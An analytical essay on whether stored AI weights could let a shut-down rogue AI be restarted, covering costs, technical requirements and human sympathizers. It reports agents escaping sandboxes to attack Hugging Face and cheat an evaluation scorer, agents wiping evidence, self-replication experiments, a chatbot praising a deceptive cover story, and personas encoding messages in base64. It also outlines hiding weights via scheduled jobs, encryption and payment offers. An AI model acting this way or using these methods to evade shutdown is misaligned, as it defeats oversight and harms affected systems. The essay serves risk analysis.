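# Who would restart a rogue AI from stored weights, and why stored copies need someone to run them

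## Stored weights, running systems and why the question arises

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored on disk as one or more files of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights, which hold what the model has learned. A weight file does nothing by itself. To get an answer from the model, someone has to load the weights into a computer's memory and run a process called inference, in which the computer uses a very long series of multiplications and additions to combine the weights with numbers that encode the question. When the computation stops, the file remains on disk, unchanged.

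Inference only produces output such as text. To browse a website or run a command, a model needs scaffolding, which is ordinary software that passes the model's output to tools, feeds the results back as new input, stores notes and starts the loop again. An "AI agent" is a model inside such scaffolding. When a news story describes an AI system that worked on something for three days, that system consists of weights, scaffolding and hardware. An operator can shut it down by stopping the scaffolding or cutting off the hardware, without altering or deleting the weights.

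Many leading developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the running model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file and anyone may download it. This difference mattered in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts shared AI models, was analysing the logs of an attack on its own systems. Its staff first sent the logs to commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts from the company's statement. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. They needed nobody's permission to do so, and it also kept the attack data and the credentials in it in house, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Such files are plentiful, with 3.27 million public model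 repositories on the platform according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

Copying a weight file is easy, like copying any other file. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers stored in the file), at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a single consumer hard drive and takes about four and a half hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. The copy is exact, and making it leaves no trace on the original.

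Getting rid of a model is harder. The owner can delete every known copy, but it is difficult to show that no others exist. A searcher can compute a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and look for matches, but only on disks they are allowed to inspect. Encrypting the file or altering even one number in a trillion changes the hash, so the search would miss that copy. A network search also can't find copies on disconnected drives.

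### The reservoir worry

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts on its own, outside the control of any responsible person or organisation. Its running population is all the copies of it that are executing at a given time, which could be one process on one rented server or many thousands of processes. A complete shutdown reduces the running population to zero.

Some people object to the word "rogue". After AI agents broke out of a test environment at OpenAI in July 2026, a security expert argued in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* that poor containment is no evidence of an AI choosing to escape, and that the models had in many ways done what their instructions demanded. Fortune (2026) quotes a similar complaint about a case at Anthropic. This is a good objection to inferring from a sandbox escape that an AI wants freedom. It is a weaker objection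 to the definition above, which depends on control rather than motive, so that even a system pursuing a goal somebody assigned to it is rogue once nobody responsible can stop it. The July agents do not clearly meet that definition, since they were running on OpenAI's machines and OpenAI did stop them, though late.

Suppose a system gets beyond anyone's control, and governments and companies then shut down every running copy. Weight files may remain on hijacked servers, in backups, or on the laptop of someone who copied them before the shutdown. These stored copies could be what epidemiologists call a reservoir, a place where a disease survives after people have cleared it elsewhere and from which it can return. The disks last for years, and the computing power needed to run a given model tends to get cheaper over that time.

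The reply is that a file has no agency, so it cannot look for a processor or persuade anyone to load it. A virus in a bat colony keeps reproducing, but a weight file on a disk is closer to a sealed vial in a freezer, which stays as it is until something outside it acts. The reservoir of stored copies is therefore only as dangerous as whoever would run them. A person or program that would do so is a restarter, as distinct from a holder, who has a copy and may not even know it. The reply applies only to inert copies, meaning weights that no running process is set to load. If someone, or the rogue AI itself before the shutdown, has scheduled a job on a server to load the weights later, the weights and the job together form a self-starting package, and a shutdown that missed the job was not complete.

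### The public record in late 2026

Whether this question is more than hypothetical depends first on whether an AI system's weights have ever escaped their developer's control. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four activities that "rogue AI" had come to cover. Breaking in is unauthorised access to someone else's system, and breaking out is getting past the containment around the AI system itself. Full escape would leave the system running where its developer cannot reach it. Insider infiltration, on a plain reading of the term, would mean an AI system abusing a trusted position inside an organisation. Sourbut writes that breaking in and breaking out have happened, while full escape and infiltration "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby". Full escape bears most directly on stored copies because it would put weights on disks beyond the developer's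 control.

Sourbut's running example is the July incident, in which AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. No model had ever solved 198 of them. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access, but they could reach an internal server for software packages. On July 8 they began exploiting a flaw in that server to get onto the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. Between July 11 and 13, they used credentials they had found exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production workers and gain administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure.

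METR, a non-profit that assesses AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research studied about 1,300 agent transcripts for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary of the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or shared credentials and infrastructure. The summary mentions no agent that joined to copy its own weights somewhere safe.

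*Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes break-outs from internal testing at both companies. Fortune also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence.

Full escape is another matter. As far as the public record goes, no frontier model's weights had left its developer's control against the developer's will through an AI system's own actions by early December 2026. (Open-weight models are a separate case, since their developers give the file away. They are not all weak models either: researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* say that China's embrace of them is closing its capability gap with the United States.)

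The lack of a known case is some evidence that none has occurred, but it isn't conclusive. In its account of the July intrusion, OpenAI lists what the agents took from Hugging Face and its users: credentials, four private code repositories, rows from private datasets and some archives, the largest of them 731 megabytes. The list does not include weights. A model of one or two terabytes would be well over a thousand times the size of that archive, and transferring it should leave a trace in network logs. But the agents were good at moving files. One of them encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public dataset. Agents also gained administrator access to a cluster in OpenAI's own cloud on July 19, and OpenAI did not connect its models with the Hugging Face attack until July 20, a week after the attack had ended.

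The Substack post *…but have the weights left the server?* calls on OpenAI to demonstrate to independent experts that no copy of the model is running on someone else's computer, and to do the same after every break-out. The writer concedes that such an escape does not seem all that likely, and says they did not ask sooner because they were embarrassed to seem alarmist. They argue that companies in other safety-critical industries have to show that their products are safe, but here everyone treated the incident as over without asking for such a demonstration. What appears to be a reader's comment under the post goes further and proposes that legislators make independent forensic access a condition of operating at this scale. Another doubts the scenario because a large model would need so much memory that the owner of any suitable machine would notice.

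The METR and Redwood investigation does not meet the Substack writer's demand. Greenblatt says explicitly that the agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not the extent of the security compromise. Nearly all the data came from July 7 to 13, although the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after that. OpenAI did bring in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. That has some value, but a company's own contractors are not quite what the Substack writer had in mind. The most reasonable reading is probably that no weights left, but this rests largely on OpenAI's own account and on nobody having seen a stray copy.

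OpenAI's handling of the weights afterwards shows how hard it is to find every copy. By July 23 its staff had reported that all workloads of the research model's family were shut down and the weights locked. On July 29 they found another checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) from the same family, with little traffic, and shut that down too. OpenAI had missed it despite having full access to its own machines and every reason to be thorough. A search across thousands of strangers' machines would have none of these advantages. After finding the checkpoint, OpenAI moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the keys that protect them. The weights behind the July attack therefore still existed after the shutdown, as guarded stored copies, and OpenAI set conditions under which its staff might run such models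 again. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control over running systems has fallen behind what those systems can do.

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, places loss of control among the risks from malfunction. It found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. It also warned that models had begun to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and treated this chiefly as a problem for testing, because dangerous capabilities might go undetected before release. Five months later, agents searching for a loophole in an evaluation broke into another company's production servers, and went from running code on a single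 worker to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The half-hour figure describes what agents could do reliably on coding tasks, whereas the July attack happened once, involved hundreds of agents, and took place with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Even so, the February figure can no longer support the view that AI agents lose track of a task before they can do anything serious outside their test environment.

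None of the break-outs has yet produced a rogue AI with copies scattered beyond its developer's reach. If one did, and the AI was then successfully shut down, four groups could restart it from a stored copy. Sympathizers would run it because they thought it deserved to exist or that its aims were right. Profit-seekers would run it for money or because it was useful to them. People with no stake in the system would run it out of curiosity or without knowing what they had loaded. AI systems already running could also load the weights themselves, without any human deciding that they should.

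## What has to happen before stored weights do anything

All four groups would face the same practical work. To run a model from disk, they need an intact weights file, matching settings and software, a machine with enough memory, and a process that loads the weights into that memory. The model can then answer questions. To act in the world, it also needs scaffolding with some instructions or saved memory, and to keep acting for long, it needs accounts, a network connection and money.

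Published lists of requirements are shorter. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, named only two things that a thief needs after getting the weights, which are computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the plan for how its numbers fit together. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a functional replica as weights, application code and runtime environment. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a copy as prompts, weights and a "harness", another word for scaffolding. RAND could leave out the rest because a human thief brings their own purposes, accounts and money. If a rogue AI has no running copies left, only a restarter can supply these.

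Air and colleagues, who work with the group Palisade Research, told AI agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working model on it. They also recorded how far each run got, using eight milestones. The last four (finding the model files, copying them, starting the model server and getting an answer) amount to a small-scale restart.

### The file and what has to come with it

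A large model usually comes as dozens of files, each holding some of its layers. If one is missing or damaged, the computation breaks at that point. Nobody can work out the lost numbers without training them again, so they have to come from another copy. This is trivial for an open-weight model. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face even though it could have copied them from its own machine. For a proprietary model, the replacement would have to come from the developer or from another stray copy.

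Encryption is a much bigger obstacle. Without the key, the file is unusable, no matter how much hardware is available. The developer, a thief, or the rogue AI itself may hold the key. An AI that encrypted its backups and kept the key only in its working notes would lose access to the backups if it lost the notes.

The weights are tables of numbers, and the inference software needs a configuration that specifies the model's architecture, including how many layers there are and how to combine the tables. It also needs the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model takes in and converts its output back into text. Without the right tokenizer, the model produces numbers that nobody can read. According to *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024), the safetensors format can store weights but not the architecture, while the older pickle format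 can store both. Developers tend to keep the configuration and tokenizer in the same folder as the weights, so anyone who copies the whole folder gets all three.

A person who had only the weights might still be able to run the model. RAND points out that the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. The architecture is also small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many more employees need to know it than need to read the weights. Anyone can download vLLM, a free program that runs most published types of model. If the architecture is unpublished, a skilled engineer or a coding agent has to write code to match it.

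### Memory and what it costs

Inference software normally holds all the weights in memory at once, preferably in the fast memory of accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly Nvidia's GPUs) that do the arithmetic. The weights take up memory equal to the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. At the common precision of 16 bits, or two bytes, a model with 500 billion parameters needs one terabyte.

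Quantization, which rounds each number more coarsely, shrinks the total. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, a 26-billion-parameter model takes 13 gigabytes and a 5-trillion-parameter model takes 2.5 terabytes. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports an estimate that some frontier models have 5 trillion parameters or more. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes a method that reduces weights to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy and takes only a few GPU-hours for a 175-billion-parameter model. Google cautions in its guide to the Gemma 4 models that lower-precision versions are generally less capable, though they may be good enough for the task.

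Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token (a word or fragment of a word). This reduces the arithmetic but doesn't save much memory. As Patel and Singh note, all the experts have to stay loaded because the next token may need any of them.

Then there is working memory. As a model reads and writes, the software keeps intermediate results for every token so far, in what engineers call the KV cache. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size as

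2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number.

The factor of two is there because the software stores two sets of numbers, keys and values. A typical 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head, at two bytes per number. That comes to about 330 kilobytes per token. A 128,000-token session, roughly the length of a novel, needs about 40 gigabytes, and a million-token session needs over 300 gigabytes.

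The memory a session needs depends on the model's design as much as on its size. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that a session of 128,000 tokens takes 66.1 gigabytes with the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but only 8.8 with DeepSeek-V2, which stores its intermediate results in compressed form. If the 500-billion-parameter model resembled Llama, it would need a little under 1.1 terabytes in total to run one long session.

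An Nvidia H200, a common accelerator in data centres, has 141 gigabytes of memory. A standard server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, which is just enough to hold the 500-billion-parameter model. The 5-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 2,500 gigabytes and needs at least 18 H200s. Eighteen would leave only 38 gigabytes for working memory and everything else, so in practice it would probably need more.

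The cloud company Nebius publishes its rates. In late November 2026, Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* put an H200 at $5.40 an hour on demand. At that rate, the minimum rents are as follows:

| Model | Bits per parameter | Memory for weights | H200s needed for weights | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 billion parameters | 4 | 13 GB | 1 | $5.40 |
| 500 billion parameters | 4 | 250 GB | 2 | $10.80 |
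| 500 billion parameters | 16 | 1 TB | 8 | $43.20 |
| 5 trillion parameters | 4 | 2.5 TB | 18 | $97.20 |
| 5 trillion parameters | 16 | 10 TB | 71 | $383.40 |

The large cloud companies rent out H200s only in servers of eight, according to Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026), so a customer who needs 18 has to take 24. At the Nebius rate that is about $130 an hour, or $3,100 a day. Jarvislabs gives a price of $10.00 to $10.60 per GPU-hour at the large clouds, which would make it $240 to $254 an hour. (Jarvislabs sells a cheaper alternative and has an interest in the comparison.)

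These figures are accurate only to within about a factor of two. For the older H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour in mid-October, well above what customers were paying. Nebius was asking $4.50 in November. It also offers spare H200s from $0.79 an hour, but can take them back at any time.

A restarter in 2026 would have faced rising GPU rents, though computing may get cheaper over a decade. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, and that on-demand capacity had sold out. In the last week of November, the rental price of the newer B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Jarvislabs warns that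 "available" on a pricing page often means a waitlist, so even a restarter with the money might have had trouble getting the machines.

Buying the hardware avoids the waitlist for rentals, but the buyer then has to power it. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 24 of them can draw about 17 kilowatts day and night, before cooling. That is near the limit of many household connections.

Small models need much less memory. CometAPI, a company that sells access to models, cites a Google estimate that the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 needs 14.4 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, including some overhead for loading but no working memory. A good gaming computer has that much. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model from the Palisade experiments falls in between. It takes up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two H100s, rented for $5 to $8 an hour.

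A restart is possible even with too little memory, since software can leave the weights on a solid-state drive and read them in as needed. CometAPI describes a tool that runs the 26-billion-parameter Gemma this way in about two gigabytes of memory. This is slow, because a conventional model goes through all its weights for every token it produces, and drives are much slower than GPU memory. Li and colleagues put the speed of GPU memory at one to five terabytes a second, while drives manage some gigabytes a second. At five gigabytes a second, a model with one terabyte of weights would take 200 seconds per token, or about a day and a half for a 500-word answer. A mixture-of-experts model would be faster because it reads only the experts it uses. Someone curious enough might put up with such delays, but an AI system trying to evade people searching for it could hardly work like that.

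Once the memory is in place, a person or a program that is already running still has to issue a command to load the file. This step often fails. In the Palisade experiments, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model copied its weights to the new machine in 27 runs and started the model server in 16 of them. Claude Opus 4.5, which was installing Qwen's weights rather than its own, started the server in 26 runs and got an answer in 6 of them. But Air and colleagues attribute most of the failures in the copying stage to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of context space, not to a lack of ability. A human can read the error message and try again the next day, so this step will not stop anyone who is at all determined.

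### From a loaded model to an agent

A loaded model produces text only when it receives input, so it needs scaffolding to keep working. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes a service that runs agents for customers, separates the model from three other components. The harness calls the model in a loop and passes on its commands, the sandbox is where those commands run, and the session log records everything that has happened. Anthropic's engineers at first kept all three in one container (a sealed-off software environment). When a container failed, the session was lost, although the weights were untouched. The engineers then moved the log out so that a new harness could fetch it after a crash and continue from the last recorded event.

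Someone who has a rogue AI's weights but not its logs can only restart the model as it was when training ended, because the weights hold only what training put there. Anthropic described a similar problem with long-running agents, writing in a sentence quoted by VentureBeat that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Any record of what the rogue AI had done since training would exist only in its logs and notes, including which servers it had taken over, which passwords worked, what it had promised to human helpers, and that somebody had shut it down.

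How much this matters depends on where the rogue behaviour came from. If training produced it, it comes back with the weights, though perhaps only in circumstances like those where it first appeared. If it came from an instruction or built up over a long session, it disappears once that text is gone. The OpenAI agents in July were mostly trying to learn how a test's scorer worked. Someone who loaded the same weights at home would get a model with the same hacking skills, and quite possibly the same readiness to cheat. But without a test to cheat on or a message board full of other agents, the model would have no particular reason to attack Hugging Face.

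Logs and notes take up very little space. A million tokens of plain text come to a few megabytes, less than a hundred-thousandth of a one-terabyte weight file, and the software can rebuild the KV cache by having the model read the text again. An AI that prepared its own backups would therefore have little reason to leave its notes out. When Air and colleagues let a model copy itself from machine to machine, it sent the original prompt along each time. Someone who stole the weights from the developer's storage, on the other hand, would probably get none of the notes, because the rogue copies would have written them elsewhere. (Some agents consist of little more than a few small text files, which another model could take up.)

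Even a complete log may not contain any working passwords. In Anthropic's service, credentials are kept in a vault outside the sandbox and never reach the harness. A rogue AI might leave passwords in its log, but the people who shut it down would surely cancel every account they could link to it. Whoever restarts the AI can supply their own accounts, as well as the network connection it needs to reach anything beyond its own machine.

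Money is easier to store than an account that others can cancel. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) treats the ability to acquire cryptocurrency as virtually the same as the ability to acquire resources, because cryptocurrency is so easily converted into them, and notes that some tests of self-replication check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet. Whoever has a wallet's secret key, a short string that fits in a notes file, controls the wallet. A restarted agent that found the key could pay for its own servers, unless someone who read the notes first, possibly whoever restarted it, had already emptied the wallet.

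### Inert, self-starting and running copies

A self-starting package has a running process that is set to load the weights, which an inert copy lacks. A running copy is one that a machine has already loaded and is executing. Most copies clearly belong to one of these three kinds, but a few are harder to classify.

Some weight files can execute code when someone opens them. According to the Python documentation's *pickle* page, an attacker can build a pickle file that runs arbitrary code during loading. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) illustrates this with a model file that contains a command to delete everything on the machine. *Models Are Codes* (2024) reports 91 malicious models found in three months on a mirror of Hugging Face, 76 of them in variants of the pickle format.

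Code hidden in a weights file runs only when a Python process opens the file, whether a person or an automated program started that process. Someone who opens the file just to inspect or convert it could therefore restart the model without meaning to, because the hidden code could start the model right away or schedule a job to do so later. The machine would still need enough memory to run the model. On an ordinary laptop, a hidden command to load a terabyte of weights would at best produce very slow inference.

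A server that restarts its services after a power cut is harder to classify. Suppose a rogue AI was running on it, and the operator had set the machine to switch on and start the same programs again when power returns. During the cut nothing is running, so the weights are inert under a strict reading of the definition. But the AI can come back without anyone deciding anything about it, because the machine will start it once the power company restores the supply. It makes more sense to treat the power cut as a pause and count the server as a self-starting package. If someone unplugs the machine and puts it in an evidence room, the copy becomes inert, since a person now has to plug it in again. Investigators should check the start-up settings before they do so.

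Whether an automatic backup can bring back a running AI depends on what it contains. Backup software that restores only a lost weight file makes another inert copy, but if it restores a complete machine, including the list of programs to start, the AI may run again. Either way, the backup software has to be running on a machine that the shutdown did not reach. Similarly, in most of their experiments, Air and colleagues saved a snapshot of the newly infected machine after a successful run and later loaded it as the starting point for the next attack. Each time, their own experiment software restored the snapshot and launched the agent.

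The simplest way to make a stored copy start itself is to pair it with a scheduled job. Many servers continuously run a small program that starts other programs at set times. If its schedule includes an entry to load the weights next March, the AI is set to restart then. Deleting that entry makes the copy inert, even though the weights are unchanged.

The job does not need expensive hardware until it is time to run the model. At the Nebius prices, a minimal server without a GPU costs about $44 a month, and cheap storage for 2.5 terabytes costs about $23. For less than $70 a month, a rogue AI could keep its weights in storage, along with a small program that would later rent the 18 or 24 accelerators. Investigators who looked only for heavy GPU use would miss this setup. But it works only while the account stays open and has money in it. When the payments stop, the provider switches off the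 server and may delete the weights too.

Finally, a rogue AI could leave a standing offer to pay anyone who runs the file. It could write the offer as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out when certain conditions are met. The computers that maintain the blockchain would only make the payment, so someone who wanted the money would still have to load the weights. The copy is therefore inert, though the offer may increase the number of people willing to restart it. But if somebody operated a program that accepted paid computing jobs automatically, without human review, the offer and that program would together make the weights self-starting.

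In each of these cases, the file does nothing until a person acts or a machine that somebody set up earlier and left able to run starts it. Restarts are hard to deter when the person doesn't know they are causing one, like the engineer who restores the power.

### Restart and re-establishment

A restart is complete once the model is running. Whether the restarted copy then becomes a problem depends on re-establishment, meaning that it sustains and copies itself without its restarter's help. If a researcher loads the weights of a former rogue AI onto a computer with no network connection and asks the model questions, the rogue population is still zero, because the researcher can switch the copy off at any moment and it can't reach another machine.

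Air and colleagues count a run as successful if the new copy answers a request. They use a separate, stricter test for whether that copy can attack another machine and install the next one. Excluding runs in which the agent refused the task, their 122-billion-parameter Qwen model produced a working copy in 19% of first attacks. Starting from a machine that an earlier run had set up, it did so in 9% of attacks on a second target and 6% on a third. The targets differed, so the copying may not account for all of the decline. A copy that fails can try again, so low success rates per attempt do not rule out spread.

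In a further experiment, the researchers gave a single prompt to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a rented machine in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the United States, installed itself and its instructions there, and launched the new copy. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped the experiment.

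This is the closest thing to re-establishment in a published experiment, but the researchers had done much of the hard part in advance. They rented all four machines, each with a suitable GPU, put a single easy vulnerability on each target, left login details where a successful attacker would find them, and gave the agent the name of the next machine. They write that finding servers with GPUs that are both reachable and open to attack is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. But success was rising fast. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, installed a working copy of Qwen in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81%. The newest models in the study date from spring 2026, so today's models would probably do better still, at least at the break-in and the installation.

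A restarted copy that doesn't steal its hardware has to pay for it. Running one copy of the 5-trillion-parameter model on 24 H200s would cost about $1.1 million a year at the Nebius rate. Air and colleagues estimate that the smaller Qwen models run on a single older GPU for $1 to $2 an hour, which comes to roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. A frontier model would be better at earning or stealing money, but it would also need far more of it. Until it has raised that money or moved to machines its restarter doesn't control, the restarter can shut it down by cancelling the rental.

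## People who would run a rogue AI out of sympathy or conviction

Whoever pays for the hardware can switch off a restarted copy at any time, but a sympathizer might not want to. Someone who runs a rogue AI for the AI's sake has reason to give it the accounts, money and network connection it lacks, and to hide it from anyone who might shut it down. One sympathizer could therefore do more to help a restarted copy establish itself than many researchers with offline machines.

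Some people might restart a rogue AI because they believe it is sentient and that shutting it down was a kind of killing. Others might miss a particular system they had grown attached to, whether or not they thought it was sentient. Still others might believe on principle that autonomous AI should exist, and may care little about any single system. These motives overlap, but they affect how someone would run the AI. An attached user may be content to chat with it, whereas someone who believes in autonomous AI would want to give it tools and money.

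Nobody is known to have restarted a rogue AI out of sympathy or conviction. The evidence comes from cases in which people tried to free, keep or set loose other kinds of AI systems.

### A rescue attempt in a basement

James, a married father in upstate New York who works in technology and is identified in press reports by his middle name, had used ChatGPT since its release, much as other people use Google. In May 2025 he began discussing the nature of AI with it. He had been giving it files of their old conversations so that it could pick up where they had left off. When it recalled earlier chats without the files, because OpenAI had extended its memory, he was shocked and decided that he had to free it (Gold, *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*, CNN, 2025).

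By June, James was trying to move the chatbot, which he called Eu, to a computer in his basement. By Gold's account, he spent nearly $1,000 on the machine; NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) puts the figure at $900. ChatGPT told him what to buy and where, and coached him as he pasted commands and scripts into the computer. He told his wife that he was building something like Amazon's Alexa, and the chatbot praised the cover story because "it buys us time". He also kept the project secret from OpenAI, which he thought would shut the chatbot down if it found out.

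James never had ChatGPT's weights, which were on OpenAI's servers, so his basement computer could not have been running the model he had been talking to. He later described the result as "very slightly cool". His case shows that a man with a job and a family would secretly work for weeks to free an AI, but not that he could have run one. Even with a frontier model's weights, his computer could at best have run the model too slowly to be useful. At the Nebius rate, $900 rents a single H200 for about a week or, for about seven hours, the 24 H200s that a 5-trillion-parameter model needs.

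The episode lasted nine weeks and ended when James read a newspaper article about Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto. ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that he had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break encryption. Partway through the article, James recognised his own story. He sent it to friends, who had known he was excited about an AI project but not how deeply he was involved. He now helps to moderate a support group of around 200 people, some of whom have been through something similar. Brooks's conviction had lasted about three weeks and ended after he checked ChatGPT's claims with Google's Gemini.

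In both cases the running chatbot sustained the belief by encouraging it for hours a day. After a complete shutdown, a rogue AI could no longer do this for its admirers, though another chatbot might. It is also hard to say how common such rescue attempts are. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, or about 560,000 people by NPR's calculation. But that figure covers delusions of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with freeing a chatbot.

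### Spiral personas

James kept his project to himself, but many other users were posting theirs on Reddit. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) went through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts there to find out what chatbots were leading their users to do. Lopez did this by hand, in case an AI assistant sabotaged the research, and had recorded 115 cases by the time a reader asked for a number.

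From about April 2025, users of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, reported that their model's persona, the character it takes on in conversation, had "awakened". These personas, which Lopez calls spiral personas, typically claimed to be self-aware, kept returning to spirals and recursion, and described the loss of memory between chats as an "ache". Users posted the personas' messages on Reddit, often with a joint signature, and in some cases the AI came to write almost everything posted under the user's name.

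Users also exchanged texts that Lopez calls seeds and spores. A seed is a short prompt intended to bring out a spiral persona in someone else's chat. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half worked. A spore is a collection of information about one persona that lets the persona's user bring it back in a new chat or on another company's model. Some users wrote guides detailed enough for people without technical skills to make spores.

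Neither contains any weights. A spore resembles the notes an agent keeps, and most large models can take on the persona it describes, so someone who wants to save that persona doesn't need a stored copy of GPT-4o. Still, these users were backing up an AI and teaching others to do the same, and they might well do this with weight files if they had any.

*Parasitic AI*, which Lopez wrote for CivAI in March 2026, reports that the persona started a project in about 30% of cases, and that its user did the work. Users made spores, set up websites and discussion groups, published manifestos (many meant for future models' training data) and campaigned for AI rights. One list of rights included existence, continuity of memory, and sanctuary. In one exchange, two personas switched to base64, which people can't read at sight, so their users probably no longer knew what they were posting. In the decoded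 text, the personas gave the attempted erasure of memory as a reason to act and set out roles for recruits, but prohibited lethal force.

All of these cases come from people who chose to post. Lopez had covered only about half of the communities on one list, reported no interviews, and estimated the total at 2,000 to tens of thousands of people. One commenter noted that most people write little or nothing online, so the true number could be over a million. The 30% figure may be too high, because someone who posts in public on behalf of an AI has already gone to some trouble for it. Lopez also names heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but these are impressions because there was no comparison group.

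Another commenter objected to calling the personas parasites. The commenter argued that if users believe the personas are sentient and in a precarious position, posting strange texts for them is a form of humanitarian aid. The aid may be misguided, but users choose to give it for their own reasons, whereas a parasite's host usually has no choice. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a text that copies itself through human hosts, without mentioning what Christians believe.

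Lopez replied that the users' consent doesn't affect whether the personas behave like parasites, since an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might also feel happy and want to share the feeling. Lopez agreed that most of the users act out of altruism and curiosity, but added that many also enjoy an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI has encouraged. Both sides think that ordinary decent motives explain much of what the users do. This is somewhat worrying, because such motives are common and the people who have them don't think they are doing anything wrong.

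OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on August 7, 2025, and about half of the accounts that Lopez was tracking have since stopped posting such material. This suggests that many users' commitment depended on the model running. The evidence is imperfect, because paying customers had GPT-4o back within days and some people may have stopped posting without changing their minds. But the other half kept posting, so if a rogue AI had a similar following, some of its followers would probably stay committed after it stopped running.

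A sympathizer may also misjudge what they are saving. According to *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's work, the underlying pattern of text is what spreads, and the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona could be sincerely peaceful and still belong to a pattern that spreads aggressively and harms people. Similarly, someone who has had months of kind conversation with a rogue AI has learned little about what the same weights would do with tools and a network connection.

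Lopez thinks that most of these personas harm their users, but still archives their spores in encrypted form and has offered to run them together in a community if funding can be found. The archive is public knowledge and contains only text, but it shows that a person can know the risks well and still feel obliged to preserve such systems and run them again.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Attachment to GPT-4o itself led to a much larger movement. OpenAI (2026) says it restored the model in August 2025 because some subscribers said they needed more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style. The company later announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, and said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition to release the model, calls that number skewed because ChatGPT had been switching people to newer models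 automatically.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days around the first withdrawal of GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it, mostly for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" also reported receiving pleas to bring back GPT-4o that GPT-4o had clearly written.

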